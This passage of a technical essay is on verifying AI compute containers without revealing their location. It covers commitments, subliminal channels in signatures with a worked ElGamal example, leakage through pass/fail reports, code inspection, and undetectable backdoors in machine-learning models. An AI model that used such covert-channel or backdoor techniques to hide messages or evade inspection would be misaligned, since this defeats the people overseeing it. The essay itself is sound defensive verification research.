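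This would suit a Prover that wants to hide its location, because the Verifier never receives the capacitances. The Verifier receives messages with a valid digital signature and concludes that the wall is intact, since the hardware could not have produced the signature without the key. Valid signatures carry no information about thunder or the outside temperature, so only their timing, or a failure, could reveal something about the location.

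Heat and damp do affect the mesh itself. The 2022 paper describes the difficulty of designing a device that tolerates ordinary changes in the environment but still reacts to an attack. If it is too sensitive, a frosty night could destroy the key and force the Prover to bring the container in, but a more tolerant device might fail to detect a fine tool. *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) counts a small needle or drill through the foil among the most critical attacks on such devices. Computing the key can also take seconds, according to Petrie and Aarne, so they would pair it with sensors that check the wall continuously and react within milliseconds.

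Size is another obstacle. Existing covers of this type protect circuit boards, and Staat and colleagues doubt that they would extend easily to whole systems. A 20-foot container has more than 70 square metres of surface. The builders could instead wrap each server or chip separately, which would leave the container's walls without sensors. But a modern AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to pass through the wrapping, so a mesh between the chip and its cooler would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. For larger, air-cooled enclosures, Petrie and Aarne suggest openings filled with metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a tool, with a radio sensor to check that nobody has disturbed the foam.

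A Verifier has good reason to ask for microphone or accelerometer readings as well as signatures. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, although they cannot say at what cost per device. If the Prover extracted the key without damaging the enclosure's wall, the signatures would keep arriving, but a microphone or accelerometer might have recorded the break-in.

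## Keeping sensor data inside privacy-preserving evaluations

Even well-chosen sensors in a shielded container will record some traces of its surroundings. Harack and colleagues therefore suggest using the readings only in privacy-preserving evaluations, so that the Verifier learns only an agreed result, such as "pass" if nothing points to tampering. Most methods of finding a location from raw data would then fail. For example, the Verifier could not compare a temperature curve with weather records, because it would never receive the curve. But even a one-word result can reveal something about the location, because it depends on readings that vary with where the container is.

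### From the sensor to the result

Suppose an accelerometer in the container records a short tremor at 14:03. The device bundles that minute's readings, calculates a cryptographic commitment to them and signs the commitment with its own key. It sends the commitment to the Verifier over the Prover's network and the readings to the Prover, which stores them. If the accelerometer takes 1,000 readings a second in each of three directions, a day of readings fills about half a gigabyte, while a day of commitments, one per minute, fills less than 50 kilobytes.

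Some weeks later, the Verifier asks to check the readings from that Tuesday. The Prover encrypts them and sends them to the neutral data centre, where computers decrypt them and check them against the commitments. The evaluation code then looks for signs of tampering, and both sides learn the result. Harack and colleagues designed this process mainly for records of AI computations, but they suggest that commitments to sensor readings could support the same checks.

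The last step is to delete the sensor data, which matters a great deal here because a few months of readings could be enough to locate the container from the weather alone. Harack and colleagues want the deletion to be verifiable. Cankaya's MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, suggests filling a machine's entire memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of it. A machine that had secretly kept the old data would not have room for all the new data, so it would fail to return some of the pieces, or return them too slowly. Filling the working memory of a whole pod of AI chips would take tens of minutes, and filling its solid-state drives would take hours. Experiments with this method are at an early stage.

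Harack and colleagues also consider calling in human assessors when software cannot settle a dispute. An assessor would send out only one bit per judgement, perhaps with a flag that both sides can see from far outside the building. But nobody can wipe an assessor's memory afterwards. This is a bigger problem for locations than for most secrets in AI, because an assessor could remember the name of a town but could not memorise a large model.

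### Commitments to predictable readings

Harack and colleagues make the commitment with a hash function, which always turns the same data into the same short string, called a hash. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from its hash, but if the data has only a few possible values, the Verifier can hash each one and look for a match.

A thermometer that reports temperatures from 0 to 50 °C in tenths of a degree has only 501 possible readings. The Verifier can hash each one and see which hash matches the commitment. It can recover a whole day of readings that the Prover never revealed, one per minute, with at most 721,440 hashes, which an ordinary laptop can calculate in about a second. Readings from less sensitive sensors are easier to guess because there are fewer possibilities, such as only two for a wire that breaks when somebody opens the wall.

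The solution is to hash each reading together with a long random value:

commitment = hash(random value, time, reading)

With a 256-bit random value, the Verifier would have to try 2²⁵⁶ combinations for every possible temperature, which is far beyond any computer. The Prover stores the random value alongside the reading and reveals both in the neutral data centre. The Prover still cannot cheat, because it would have to find a different reading and random value that give the same hash. Every reading needs a new random value. Otherwise, identical readings would produce identical hashes, and the Verifier could see when the temperature returned to an earlier level.

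Harack and colleagues do not mention a random value in their description of commitments. This hardly matters for long records of AI computations, since nobody could guess them in full. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a design that uses commitments to encrypted network traffic, which is also unpredictable. Sensor readings are short and easy to guess, so a designer who copied the commitment scheme from AI records without adding a random value would reveal most of them.

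If the Verifier's engineers built the sensor, they could use the random value to leak the container's location. Hidden software in the sensor could estimate the position and send it one bit at a time. To send a 1, the software would try random values until the commitment ended in a 1, which takes two attempts on average. Each commitment would look normal, but 24 of them, sent over 24 minutes, would be enough to give the position to within a kilometre. This is called a subliminal channel, a way to hide a message in the values a sender is free to choose when creating an ordinary-looking cryptographic message. Simmons warned that sensors in missile silos could leak information in the same way.

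To prevent this, the Prover can load a secret number into the sensor before the container leaves the inspection site. The sensor calculates every random value from that number and the time by a fixed formula, so the Prover can recalculate each commitment from the readings and hold back any that differ. Cankaya uses the same kind of check for devices that record network traffic. The Prover recalculates every hash from its own copy of the traffic, and the devices send no time stamps, because the last digits of a time stamp could hide a message.

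### Where the evaluation runs

The readings would be safest from theft if they never left the container. A small computer inside could evaluate them and send out only the result. Cankaya proposes something similar for large data centres at known addresses, where the evaluating computers are in a sealed area on the Prover's site. Confidential data never leaves the site, even in encrypted form, and the sensors that monitor for suspicious radio or sound signals send the Verifier only an alarm.

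Cankaya, however, relies on cameras, guards and occasional inspections, and doubts that seals alone will stop a highly capable state in the near future. Inspectors cannot visit a hidden container without learning where it is, so the Prover would be alone with the evaluating computer for months. If it managed to alter that computer, every report would be a "pass". A Verifier might accept an alarm from inside the container as one of several sources of evidence, but would be unwise to rely on it alone.

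The Prover could instead send the readings to one of its ordinary data centres, which has a public address and can receive inspectors. Cankaya's evaluation area would suit such a site. It contains at least three computers with different hardware and software, one trusted by the Prover, one by the Verifier and one by a third party. All the computers receive the same data, and no result leaves unless they agree. The Verifier's questions enter through a one-way optical link. The Prover receives a copy of everything that goes out. Its equipment also converts the outgoing light into an electrical signal and back again, which removes any message hidden in the light itself.

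This arrangement doesn't need a chip that both sides trust, but the Verifier's computer could still send a message by disagreeing on purpose. Each disagreement stops the release of a result, and the Verifier can see that the release has stopped. Cankaya notes that every deliberate fault can leak one bit, so the two sides need to agree on how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate. When the secret is a location, the limit has to be very low, because a few well-timed faults could reveal to the Verifier which of several bases to look at.

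*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes two ways to use an enclosure for the evaluation. The Prover can run the computation inside an enclosure that the Verifier controls, or the Verifier can run it inside one that the Prover controls. A Prover that wants to hide a location should prefer to control the enclosure, because it can then block any outgoing signal from the Verifier's equipment. However, the Prover could also interfere with that equipment.

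The ICML design is meant to stop the Prover from secretly sending out the results of forbidden computations. The Verifier picks an output at random, and the Prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs would have predicted it. The better the prediction, the less room for a hidden message. A Prover could apply the same idea to the Verifier's evaluation by recalculating each result and releasing it only if the recalculation matches. That would catch a message added to a result, but it would not catch a correct result that depends on the location.

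Harack and colleagues favour a neutral data centre that neither side has to itself. Each side might keep the right to wipe or destroy every memory device there if the other attacked. But the data centre would receive readings from many containers, so a single theft there could expose more containers than a theft anywhere else. Harack and colleagues say that such a facility faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution. The Prover could limit the damage by sending readings from one container at a time and insisting that they be deleted before it sends the next set.

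### TEEs, zero-knowledge proofs and multiparty computation

A TEE lets both sides use one computer without showing each other their data. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that the chip encrypts the protected program's memory, and that both sides can use remote attestation to confirm that the agreed program is running before they send it anything. The protection covers only what happens inside the chip, so the readings still leak if the program itself sends them to another machine. Gloria Z considers the difficulty of auditing the hardware the biggest problem with using TEEs for AI governance.

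Researchers with physical access have defeated several leading commercial trusted execution environments (TEEs), so neither side can safely rely on a TEE that the other side holds. A TEE is therefore a poor choice for a hidden container, but more plausible in a building that both sides guard.

A zero-knowledge proof lets the Prover convince the Verifier that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. The statement could be that none of the accelerometer readings behind Tuesday's commitments exceeded 0.1 metres per second squared. The Prover calculates the proof on its own computers, so it never hands over the readings, and the two sides do not need a neutral data centre for this check. Harack and colleagues regard such proofs as close to ideal but impractical for AI computations at scale, and Cankaya keeps them as a fallback until they mature. According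 to Gloria Z, proving which model produced an output slows the model down by several orders of magnitude.

Checking sensor readings takes far less computation than running an AI model. A model with 70 billion parameters performs roughly 140 billion operations to produce one short word, while comparing a full day of the accelerometer's readings with a threshold takes about 260 million. The proof must also show that the readings match the commitments, which adds considerable work, though designers can choose hash functions that suit such proofs. These counts suggest that the proofs could become practical for sensors well before they do for AI models, but this still needs to be tested in a trial.

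Their weakness is that the Prover has to know the exact test. Harack and colleagues want the Verifier to keep some test content secret, because a Prover that knows the content can prepare for the test. For example, if the Prover knows that the alarm threshold is 0.1, its engineers can practise on a copy of the container until they can open the wall without exceeding 0.09.

Secure multiparty computation lets both sides keep their inputs secret. Suppose a reading is 21. The Prover splits it into two numbers, chosen at random, that add up to 21, such as 58 and −37. It keeps one and gives the other to the Verifier, who learns nothing from a single random number. If each side adds up its own numbers for the day and they exchange only the totals, they learn the sum of the day's readings but not the individual readings. The two sides can also compare each reading with a secret threshold, but this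 takes many more messages and much more computation.

The computation would also have to include the commitments, or the Prover could enter false readings. Harack and colleagues mention multiparty computation only as a way for several parties to jointly issue licences for AI chips. Applied to sensor data, the technique would let the Verifier test for drilling without revealing what the test looks for. But it would also let the Verifier enter a test that responds to the container's location, without the Prover being able to see this.

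### Red and green lights on nuclear warheads

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. They want to confirm that an object is a real warhead, but measuring its radiation would reveal its design. The proposed solution is an information barrier, a device that measures the radiation, compares it with agreed criteria and shows only a green or red light.

In August 2000, American scientists at Los Alamos demonstrated such a system to a Russian delegation. It measured plutonium from a nuclear weapon inside a closed container and checked six properties, including whether the plutonium was of weapons grade and whether there was more than an agreed amount of it. The visitors saw a light for each property but did not see the measurements.

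In the UK-Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, scientists from both countries studied how a state without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of a warhead. Together they designed and built an information barrier with a gamma-ray detector and deliberately simple electronics. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear power, Britain played the inspector, and a radioactive cobalt source replaced the plutonium. The project showed that a nuclear and a non-nuclear state could jointly develop such a device without exposing weapons secrets.

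It is much harder to ensure that nobody has altered the device since the last inspection. The warhead's owner fears that the device secretly stores its measurements, and the inspector fears that the green light comes on whatever is in the box. A common proposal is to build many identical copies, use some, and let the inspectors take apart others chosen at random. No arms control treaty has yet used an information barrier to confirm real warheads. According to Cankaya, three decades of research have not produced electronics that both sides trust, except for extremely simple chips. A sensor check may be simple enough to run on such a chip, but a modern AI processor with a TEE is much more complex.

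The nuclear devices also had an easier task in that an inspector sees one set of lights for each warhead and cannot change the warhead's radiation from outside. A container would report repeatedly for months, and the Verifier can influence its readings from a distance.

### How much a pass or fail can reveal

Harack and colleagues recognise that evaluation results can leak secrets. In their example, a Verifier tests whether the Prover's AI model recognises a certain camouflage pattern, and the result would expose a possible weakness of the Prover's army. A container's location is easier to leak this way than most secrets because it takes so little information to describe.

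A country of 10 million square kilometres, about the size of Canada, contains 10 million squares with sides of one kilometre. The answer to a question with two equally likely answers carries one bit of information, and a good question halves the number of squares that remain. Finding one square requires

log₂(10,000,000) ≈ 23.3 bits

so 24 well-chosen yes-or-no answers could be enough. The Verifier does not even have to wait for one answer before it chooses the next question. It can number the squares in binary, which takes 24 digits, and use each report to send one digit. A month of daily pass-or-fail reports has room for 30. If the Verifier already has a list of 16 likely bases, it needs only four.

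In general, n reports that can each take k different values carry at most

n × log₂(k) bits

Here k must count every outcome the Verifier can distinguish. If a report can be missing as well as "pass" or "fail", k is three, and 30 reports can carry 47.5 bits. More detailed results raise the limit quickly. In Cankaya's design, a result that shows a violation may point to the hashes of the suspicious data. If each hash covers one minute of sensor readings, a daily report that names one suspicious minute or none has 1,441 possible values and can carry 10.5 bits, so three reports are enough to encode the position. The named minute is also an arrival time, which the Verifier can use for multilateration.

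The limit applies to the worst case, in which the Verifier has managed to write the evaluation code to send the position. About half of the reports would then be "fail", which the Prover would be unlikely to miss. An honest evaluation usually leaks far less. If it produces a "fail" on one day in a thousand, a month of daily reports carries only about 0.34 bits on average, because the Verifier expects a "pass" almost every time. If every "fail" comes from a broken sensor, none of that information is about the location.

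But a Verifier can exploit honest code by changing what the sensors record. Suppose the container reports each day whether anything has disturbed it, and a large blast within 10 kilometres would count as a disturbance. The Verifier arranges a blast and waits for the report. A "pass" rules out a circle of 314 square kilometres, a tiny part of a country of 10 million square kilometres. Searching the whole country this way would take nearly 32,000 blasts, or 87 years at one a day, and each report would reveal about 0.0005 bits on average. A "fail", however, would narrow the location to that circle, revealing about 15 bits, unless something else had disturbed the container that day. A single report can exceed the limit because the limit applies to the average over all possible results, and a "fail" was very unlikely.

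The search becomes realistic when the Verifier has a list of bases. If there are 16 candidates, far enough apart that each blast affects only one, the Verifier would need at most 15 blasts to find the right base. An event that disturbed sensors at eight of the bases at once would halve the list, and four such events could identify the right one. The Verifier can wait for storms and earthquakes instead of setting off blasts. If the container reports disturbances on three days and only one of the 16 bases had a violent storm on all three, that base is a good candidate.

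### Fewer reports

The simplest remedy is to report less often. If the container reports once a month, 24 answers take two years instead of 24 days. If it also moves every month, each location is exposed to only one report, which on average can at best halve a list of equally likely bases. But the Verifier then waits longer for results, and Harack and colleagues note that Verifiers generally want them soon, so that a Prover cannot break the rules for long undetected. With monthly reports, a Prover could open the container on the first day and have four weeks to use the altered hardware.

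A monthly report should cover every day of the month. Checking one randomly chosen day in twenty would also reduce the number of reports, and it would make the Verifier's blasts less useful, because most would fall on unchecked days. Random checks work well against a Prover that has to break the rules every day, as in a long training run. But a break-in may take only a few hours, and the Verifier would have just a 5 per cent chance of checking the day it happened.

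### One result for many containers

The Prover could also ask for a joint result, but this would give only limited protection. If 50 containers share one report, a "fail" does not reveal which of them recorded a disturbance. However, a Verifier that set off a blast near a certain base the day before would have reason to think that at least one container is there, and an attacker does not need to know which one. A "pass" would also rule out the area around the blast for all 50 containers.

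The Verifier also loses information, because after a real break-in it knows only that one of 50 containers has a problem. The two sides would then have to either bring in all 50 for inspection, which would put the whole fleet on the road, or evaluate each one separately, which would give up the advantage of the joint result.

### Noise and a privacy budget

The neutral data centre could also make the reports slightly unreliable by tossing a weighted coin for each one to decide whether to reverse the result. Differential privacy, a mathematical theory of such noise, measures the protection with a number called ε (epsilon). Applied to locations, it guarantees that no result is more than e^ε times as likely at one location as at another, where e is about 2.72. The values of ε for successive reports add up, and the total that the Prover is willing to accept is called the privacy budget.

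If the budget is 1 and the Verifier starts with ten equally likely bases, all the reports together can raise its confidence in the right base from 10 per cent to at most 23 per cent, whatever it asks. The reports must stop when the budget runs out, but the Prover can start a new budget if the container moves to an unrelated place.

This guarantee is strong, but it leaves the Verifier with very little information. The table shows how increasing the noise affects a single container's reports. The fourth column assumes that the evaluation code uses every report as efficiently as possible to send a position. The last column shows how many reports the Verifier needs to recognise a container with lasting damage from tampering, with false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 5 per cent each.

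| Reports that are correct | ε per report | Most that one report can carry | Reports needed to send a position | Reports needed to recognise tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no limit | 1 bit | 24 | 1 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.53 bits | 44 | 3 |
| 73% | 1 | 0.16 bits | 146 | 11 |
| 52.5% | 0.1 | 0.0018 bits | about 13,000 | about 1,100 |

Noise makes it harder to send a position, but it makes honest monitoring harder by a larger factor. In the last row, sending a position takes about 540 times as many reports as without noise, and recognising tampering takes 1,100 times as many. A privacy budget of 1 spread over a year of daily reports would make each report correct 50.07 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. For one container, sending a few reliable reports is better than sending many noisy ones.

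Noise works better on a joint result. Suppose 100 containers share a report of the number of failures, and the computer adds a random number that is typically about 1 and exceeds 5 in either direction less than 1 per cent of the time. Ten failures would stand out clearly, but the Verifier could not tell whether a particular container had failed. Such a report has an ε of 1 for each container. The Verifier would notice if the Prover tampered with a large part of its fleet, but would probably miss the opening of a single container. The privacy guarantee also weakens if ten containers stand at the same base, because one blast can then change the count by ten. The ε for that base is 10, so a result could be up to 22,000 times as likely with the containers there as with them elsewhere.

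### Letting the Prover see results first

The Prover can ask to see every result before the Verifier does. It can then recalculate the result from its own copy of the readings, confirm that the report has the agreed format, and look up whether there was a storm or an explosion near the container that day. If there was, a "fail" would reveal something about the location.

It is difficult to decide what the Prover may do next. If it can withhold a result without giving a reason, it can also hide a real break-in, and the Verifier can no longer trust the reports. If it has to explain the disturbance, the explanation reveals the location more clearly than the result would. If the agreement treats every withheld result as a failure, the Verifier learns as much from a withheld result as from a "fail". Harack and colleagues describe a similar dilemma for evaluation code, where a Prover that rejects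 a reasonable test may look guilty.

One compromise is to give the Prover a few vetoes, perhaps two a year, each followed by an inspection after the container has moved. The Verifier would still examine the hardware, though later than it wanted, and by then the old location would be out of date. But each extra inspection gives satellites another chance to follow the container.

Reviewing individual results is also a weak defence against evaluation code that the Verifier wrote to reveal the location. On a quiet day, a "pass" looks the same whether the program checked for drilling or estimated the longitude, so the Prover has to examine the code before letting it read any data.

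## Inspection of the evaluation code by the monitored party

Suppose the Verifier submits a short program that should read a day of accelerometer data and report "fail" if any reading exceeded 0.1 metres per second squared. A few extra lines make it also report "fail" if the faint tremor from a quarry blast at 14:02 arrived after 14:03. The result would then help the Verifier work out whether the container is more than about 360 kilometres from the quarry. Harack and colleagues want the Prover to look for this kind of attack when it inspects the code.

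To rule out such an attack, the Prover has to establish that the source code computes the agreed result and nothing else. It also has to establish that the program running in the neutral data centre was built from that code, because the Verifier could show harmless code and run something different. The messages that leave the building must also carry only the result, because the device that signs the program's reports could add a hidden message even if the program itself does not.

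### From source code to running program

The Prover's engineers begin by reading the code. A threshold check is only a page or two long, but an ordinary computer runs it on top of an operating system, and the Linux kernel alone has more than 30 million lines. The Prover should therefore insist on a very simple machine that runs little besides the check. Harack and colleagues also suggest strict coding rules that divide programs into small modules with narrowly defined behaviour.

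They cite precedents for such inspections from Microsoft and Huawei, which let governments examine source code in tightly controlled rooms. In 2018 and 2019, the oversight board for Huawei's inspection centre in Britain said it could give only limited assurance about Huawei's equipment, partly because inspectors could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. Huawei's build process did not reliably produce the same program from the same source.

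A reproducible build solves this problem. A compiler translates source code into the machine code that a computer runs. Two translations of the same source often differ slightly, for example because the compiler inserts the date. If programmers remove the causes of these differences, the Prover and the Verifier can each compile the source on their own computers and should get identical files. They can confirm this by comparing hashes.

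The compiler itself may be compromised. In 1984, Unix co-creator Ken Thompson explained how a compiler could insert a backdoor into the programs it translates and into every new version of itself, leaving no trace in any source code. David Wheeler later developed a test for this. The inspector translates the compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to translate the same source again. If the original compiler has not been tampered with, the final file should match it bit for bit.

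Inspectors must also examine the build instructions and data files. In 2024 the programmer Andres Freund discovered a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. The attacker had hidden the backdoor's machine code in files that looked like damaged test data, and a script in the published package unpacked it during the build. Freund found the backdoor because logging in to his computer took half a second longer than usual.

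Remote attestation can then show that the approved program is the one running. As Gloria Z explains, the chip hashes each piece of software as it starts and adds the hash to a running record:

new record = hash(old record, hash of the next program)

Changing any byte changes the final record. The chip signs this record with a key that its manufacturer has certified, and the Prover compares it with the record its own build should produce. Gloria Z points out that a match shows only which program is running, so someone still has to establish that the program is harmless. The Prover must also trust the manufacturer, which may be a company in the Verifier's country.

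The Prover needs attestation less in Cankaya's evaluation area, where the Prover's own computer runs the Prover's own build of the code and can block any result that differs. This check would not stop the attack with the quarry blast, because all the computers would run the same rigged source code and produce the same result.

Cankaya also wants Verifiers to re-examine old records with newer software, because a cheating Prover would then have to anticipate tests that nobody has written yet. A Prover that wants to hide its location would have to inspect every new version of the software in full. It would also have to keep old sensor readings, which the Verifier might later use to work out where the Prover's containers usually go.

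### Noninterference

Computer scientists have a precise term for a program that keeps a secret input out of its output. The program has noninterference if changing the secret never changes the output:

output(secret A, other inputs) = output(secret B, other inputs)

This must be true for every possible A and B. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the idea in 1982. The container's location affects the readings themselves, so the Prover cannot simply delete it as it could a separate input. A tamper alarm has to depend on the readings, because a program whose output never depended on them would report "pass" even while someone was cutting through the wall.

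The Prover can ask for a weaker property. Let f be the agreed question, in this case whether any reading exceeded 0.1. Two sets of readings that give the same answer to f must then produce the same output:

if f(readings A) = f(readings B), then output(readings A) = output(readings B)

The output can then reveal nothing beyond the answer to f. In the example, the Prover could replace any reading below 0.1 with any other value below 0.1, and the output would have to stay the same. A distant tremor of 0.01 would have no effect on the output, whenever it arrived. The rigged program violates this rule, because moving the tremor from 14:02:50 to 14:03:10 changes "pass" to "fail". A correct answer to f can still leak something, for instance after a blast close to the container, so the two sides also have to choose f carefully.

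Software called an information-flow analyser can help check the rule. It marks the readings as secret and follows them through the program. It also marks any variable that receives a copy of a reading or is set by a decision based on one. For example, if the program sets a variable to 1 when the tremor is late, that variable reveals something about the tremor even though it doesn't contain a reading. The analyser lists every path from the readings to the output. In the honest program, the only path goes through the comparison with 0.1.

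Engineers can prove the property for all possible inputs if the program is small. The largest well-known example is seL4, an operating system core with about 10,000 lines of code. Its developers first proved that the code meets its specification, which took more than ten person-years. In 2013 they proved that it can prevent programs from passing information to one another without permission. A threshold check is perhaps a hundredth of that size, so a proof should be feasible. The proof would depend on the two sides writing down f correctly.

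The seL4 proof does not cover timing. A guide from the NCSC, a former US government centre for computer security, divides covert channels into storage channels, which hide a message in stored data, and timing channels, which hide it in the timing of events. The rigged program could always report "pass" but take a millisecond longer when the tremor was late. The Prover can prevent this by releasing every result at a fixed hour.

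### Replaying recorded data with artificial events

The Prover can also test the finished program without knowing how it works. The Prover records several weeks of readings from a container of its own, runs the evaluation on them, then adds an artificial event and runs the evaluation again. It might add a weak tremor at 14:03, move it to 14:04, or shift it by a few seconds to imitate a container 20 kilometres farther away. For other sensors, it could add thunder, replace the temperature curve with that of another town, or substitute the mains frequency of another grid. If the change does not affect the answer to the agreed question, the report must stay the same.

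Such tests are quick to run, because checking a day of accelerometer readings takes an ordinary processor less than a second. If 3,000 randomly chosen changes have no effect on the output, then with 95 per cent confidence, fewer than one in 1,000 changes of the same kind would affect it. If a million changes have no effect, the limit falls to three in a million.

A hostile Verifier could write a program that reacts only to a pattern that random tests would almost never include, such as two tremors exactly 17.3 seconds apart. The program might also detect that it is being tested. Volkswagen's engine software detected official emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and reduced the car's emissions until the test was over. The Prover should therefore replay data that look real in every respect, including their dates.

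The Prover can also record which lines of the program run during the tests. If a separate line responds to a trigger, such as an unusual pair of tremors, that line will not run on ordinary data, and the Prover can ask the Verifier to explain or delete it. This check can miss a trigger hidden in a long table of numbers that the program compares with the readings, because all the program's lines may run every day.

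### Simmons and the missile silos

A correct program can still leak the data centre's location through the form of its report. Harack and colleagues mention that a computer could hide data in the least significant bits of its numbers, which people normally take for noise. A standard 64-bit floating-point number stores its digits in 52 bits, so a score of about 0.97 has ample room for a position, which takes 24 bits. Allowing only "pass" or "fail" removes this channel, but each report also carries a digital signature to show it is authentic. A signature can hide a message too, as Simmons discovered when he studied the plan for sensors in missile silos.

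According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the United States was considering a plan in 1978 to let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. A sealed unit in each silo would detect whether a missile was there and send a signed answer. The Soviet Union would supply the cryptographic part of the unit, because it had to be able to check the signatures and the United States had to be unable to forge them. The Soviet Union could then query all the silos and count the missiles, but the answers would not reveal which silo each came from.

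Simmons worked at Sandia National Laboratories, which was helping to design the hardware. He realised that the Soviet component could be built so that the same answer had several valid signatures, and that the choice of signature could carry hidden information. This was the original subliminal channel. Ten bits have 1,024 combinations, enough to number 1,000 silos. The Americans could have inspected every message and found only a correct answer with a valid signature.

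Parts of this story may be wrong, though that doesn't affect the mathematics, which anyone can check. SALT II did not limit the United States to a small number of Minuteman missiles hidden among many silos. That plan sounds more like the one for the MX, so Simmons may have confused the two when he wrote about it 20 years later. His earlier account, *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (1985), connects the problem with monitoring a ban on nuclear tests and does not mention silos. Anderson's 1996 paper on hidden messages, *Stretching the Limits of Steganography*, says that the two countries wanted sensors that would report the number of missiles but not their location, although Anderson may have learned this from Simmons.

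In the simplest version, which the 1985 paper explains, the sender has two secret encryption keys and the host country has one decryption key that works for both. The host decrypts each message, sees the expected text and lets it pass. The receiver knows both secret keys, so it can work out whether the sender used the first, which means 0, or the second, which means 1.

In this early version, the hidden message made forgery easier. Simmons gives the example of a 48-bit message followed by 16 zeros, which show that it is authentic. Without a hidden message, a random forgery would succeed once in 65,536 attempts. Hiding ten bits to name a silo would leave only six for authentication, so one forgery in 64 would succeed. Newer signature schemes did not have this drawback. In the ElGamal scheme, the signer has a secret key u and picks a new random number r for each message m. The signature consists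 of two numbers, x and y:

x = wʳ (mod p)

m = u × x + r × y (mod p − 1)

The numbers p and w are public, and "mod" means the remainder after division. Normally only the signer knows r, but a receiver who also knows u can calculate it from the second equation. The signer can therefore hide a message by using it as r. Take p = 23, w = 5 and u = 3. To hide the number 7 in a signature on the message 10, the signer sets r to 7 and gets x = 17 and y = 13. The host sees a valid signature, and the receiver solves the second equation for r and gets 7.

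Real signatures use far larger numbers. By 1998, Simmons estimated that the most popular schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in one signature, enough to encode a container's position eight times. If the Verifier built a sensor and knows its signing key, and the sensor has determined the container's location, a single signed commitment could reveal that location to the Verifier.

### Signatures that leave nothing to choose

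In some modern signature schemes, such as Ed25519, the device is supposed to calculate r from its secret key and the message, so that the same message always gets the same signature. This does not protect the Prover, because a dishonest device can still pick r freely and produce a valid signature, and the Prover would need the secret key to notice.

The Prover needs a scheme in which each message has only one valid signature. RSA signatures with fixed padding have this property, as do the newer BLS signatures. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a signature is valid and therefore the only one possible. With RSA, the Prover must first check that the public key is properly formed, because a rigged key can allow several signatures for one message. The key itself could also contain hidden information, but it can't reveal the position of a hiding place that the Prover hasn't chosen yet.

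Alternatively, the Prover's network gateway can help choose r. The device picks a random number a and sends the gateway wᵃ, which fixes a without revealing it. The gateway replies with a random number b, and the device must sign with r = a + b. The gateway checks that x equals wᵃ × wᵇ (mod p) and blocks the signature if it does not. Because the device had to fix a before it saw b, it cannot choose r to encode a hidden message. *A Progress Report on Subliminal-Free Channels* (Burmester, Desmedt and colleagues, 1996) covers research into communication without such messages.

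Even here, the device can leak information by faking a breakdown and signing again until the last bit of the signature matches the bit being sent. This could leak about one bit per signature, with one breakdown on average. The gateway therefore has to count breakdowns and stop the device after a few. A scheme with only one valid signature per message avoids this problem because trying again gives the same result.

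Adding noise is a weaker remedy. Anderson uses the term "active warden" for someone who alters messages to destroy any hidden ones. The warden can remove a hidden message completely if it is separate from the visible one, but can usually only reduce the rate at which hidden information gets through if the sender spreads it through noisy data in places that only a secret key reveals. In Anderson's example, the sender changes one bit in each block of a hundred to make the number of ones even or odd, as the hidden message requires.

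If a rigged accelerometer did this with the last bit of each reading, and the Prover's gateway flipped 1 per cent of those bits at random, each block would carry only about 0.013 bits of the hidden message. Sending a position would then take about 190,000 readings, which an accelerometer that records 3,000 readings a second produces in about a minute. Adding noise to raw readings at the gateway would therefore not protect the location, which is another reason to let only a one-word result reach the Verifier.

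### How well inspection works

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, sponsored the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers compete to write harmful code that looks innocent. The task came from nuclear arms control. Entrants had to write a short program that compares the gamma rays from a supposed warhead with a reference measurement and reports whether they match. The program had to work properly in normal use but let the owner pass off an object without nuclear material as a warhead.

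Linus Åkesson won with a program in which the same name stood for a 64-bit number in one file and a 32-bit number in another. Each file looked correct by itself, but the program misread measurements passed between them. Several other entrants exploited "not a number", a value that a computer produces for calculations such as zero divided by zero. Testing whether this value exceeds a limit always gives "false", so a program that rejects a warhead only if the difference exceeds a limit will not reject it when the difference is "not a number".

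Someone could hide the same trick in a threshold check for a container. The contest shows that a page of code can be enough to hide such a trick, but it did not measure how often trained inspectors would miss one. The judges rewarded concealment and already knew that every program was dishonest. Automatic tools might catch some tricks, and both sides could agree to use a programming language that does not allow them.

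Trained AI models are harder to inspect than handwritten code. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proves that whoever trains a classifier can add a backdoor that changes its answer when the input contains a secret pattern. The first method works for any classifier, and an inspector who can only try inputs has no practical way to tell the altered model from the original. The second works for certain simple types of model and is undetectable even to an inspector who has all the model's parameters and its training data. Both results rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

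A Verifier might find it hard to use such a cryptographic backdoor on a container, because it requires precise changes to the input, and rock and steel distort a tremor before it reaches the accelerometer. But a Verifier may not need one. It could train a model to recognise drilling and also to react slightly to the weather of one region, and nobody yet knows how to detect this reaction reliably by inspecting the model's weights. A Prover that wants to protect a location should accept only handwritten rules, or a model that it has trained itself by an agreed method.

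AI systems have become much better at finding flaws in ordinary code. In August 2025, in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defence research agency DARPA, the competing systems together found 54 of the 70 flaws that the organisers had planted, and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. Early in 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them highly serious.

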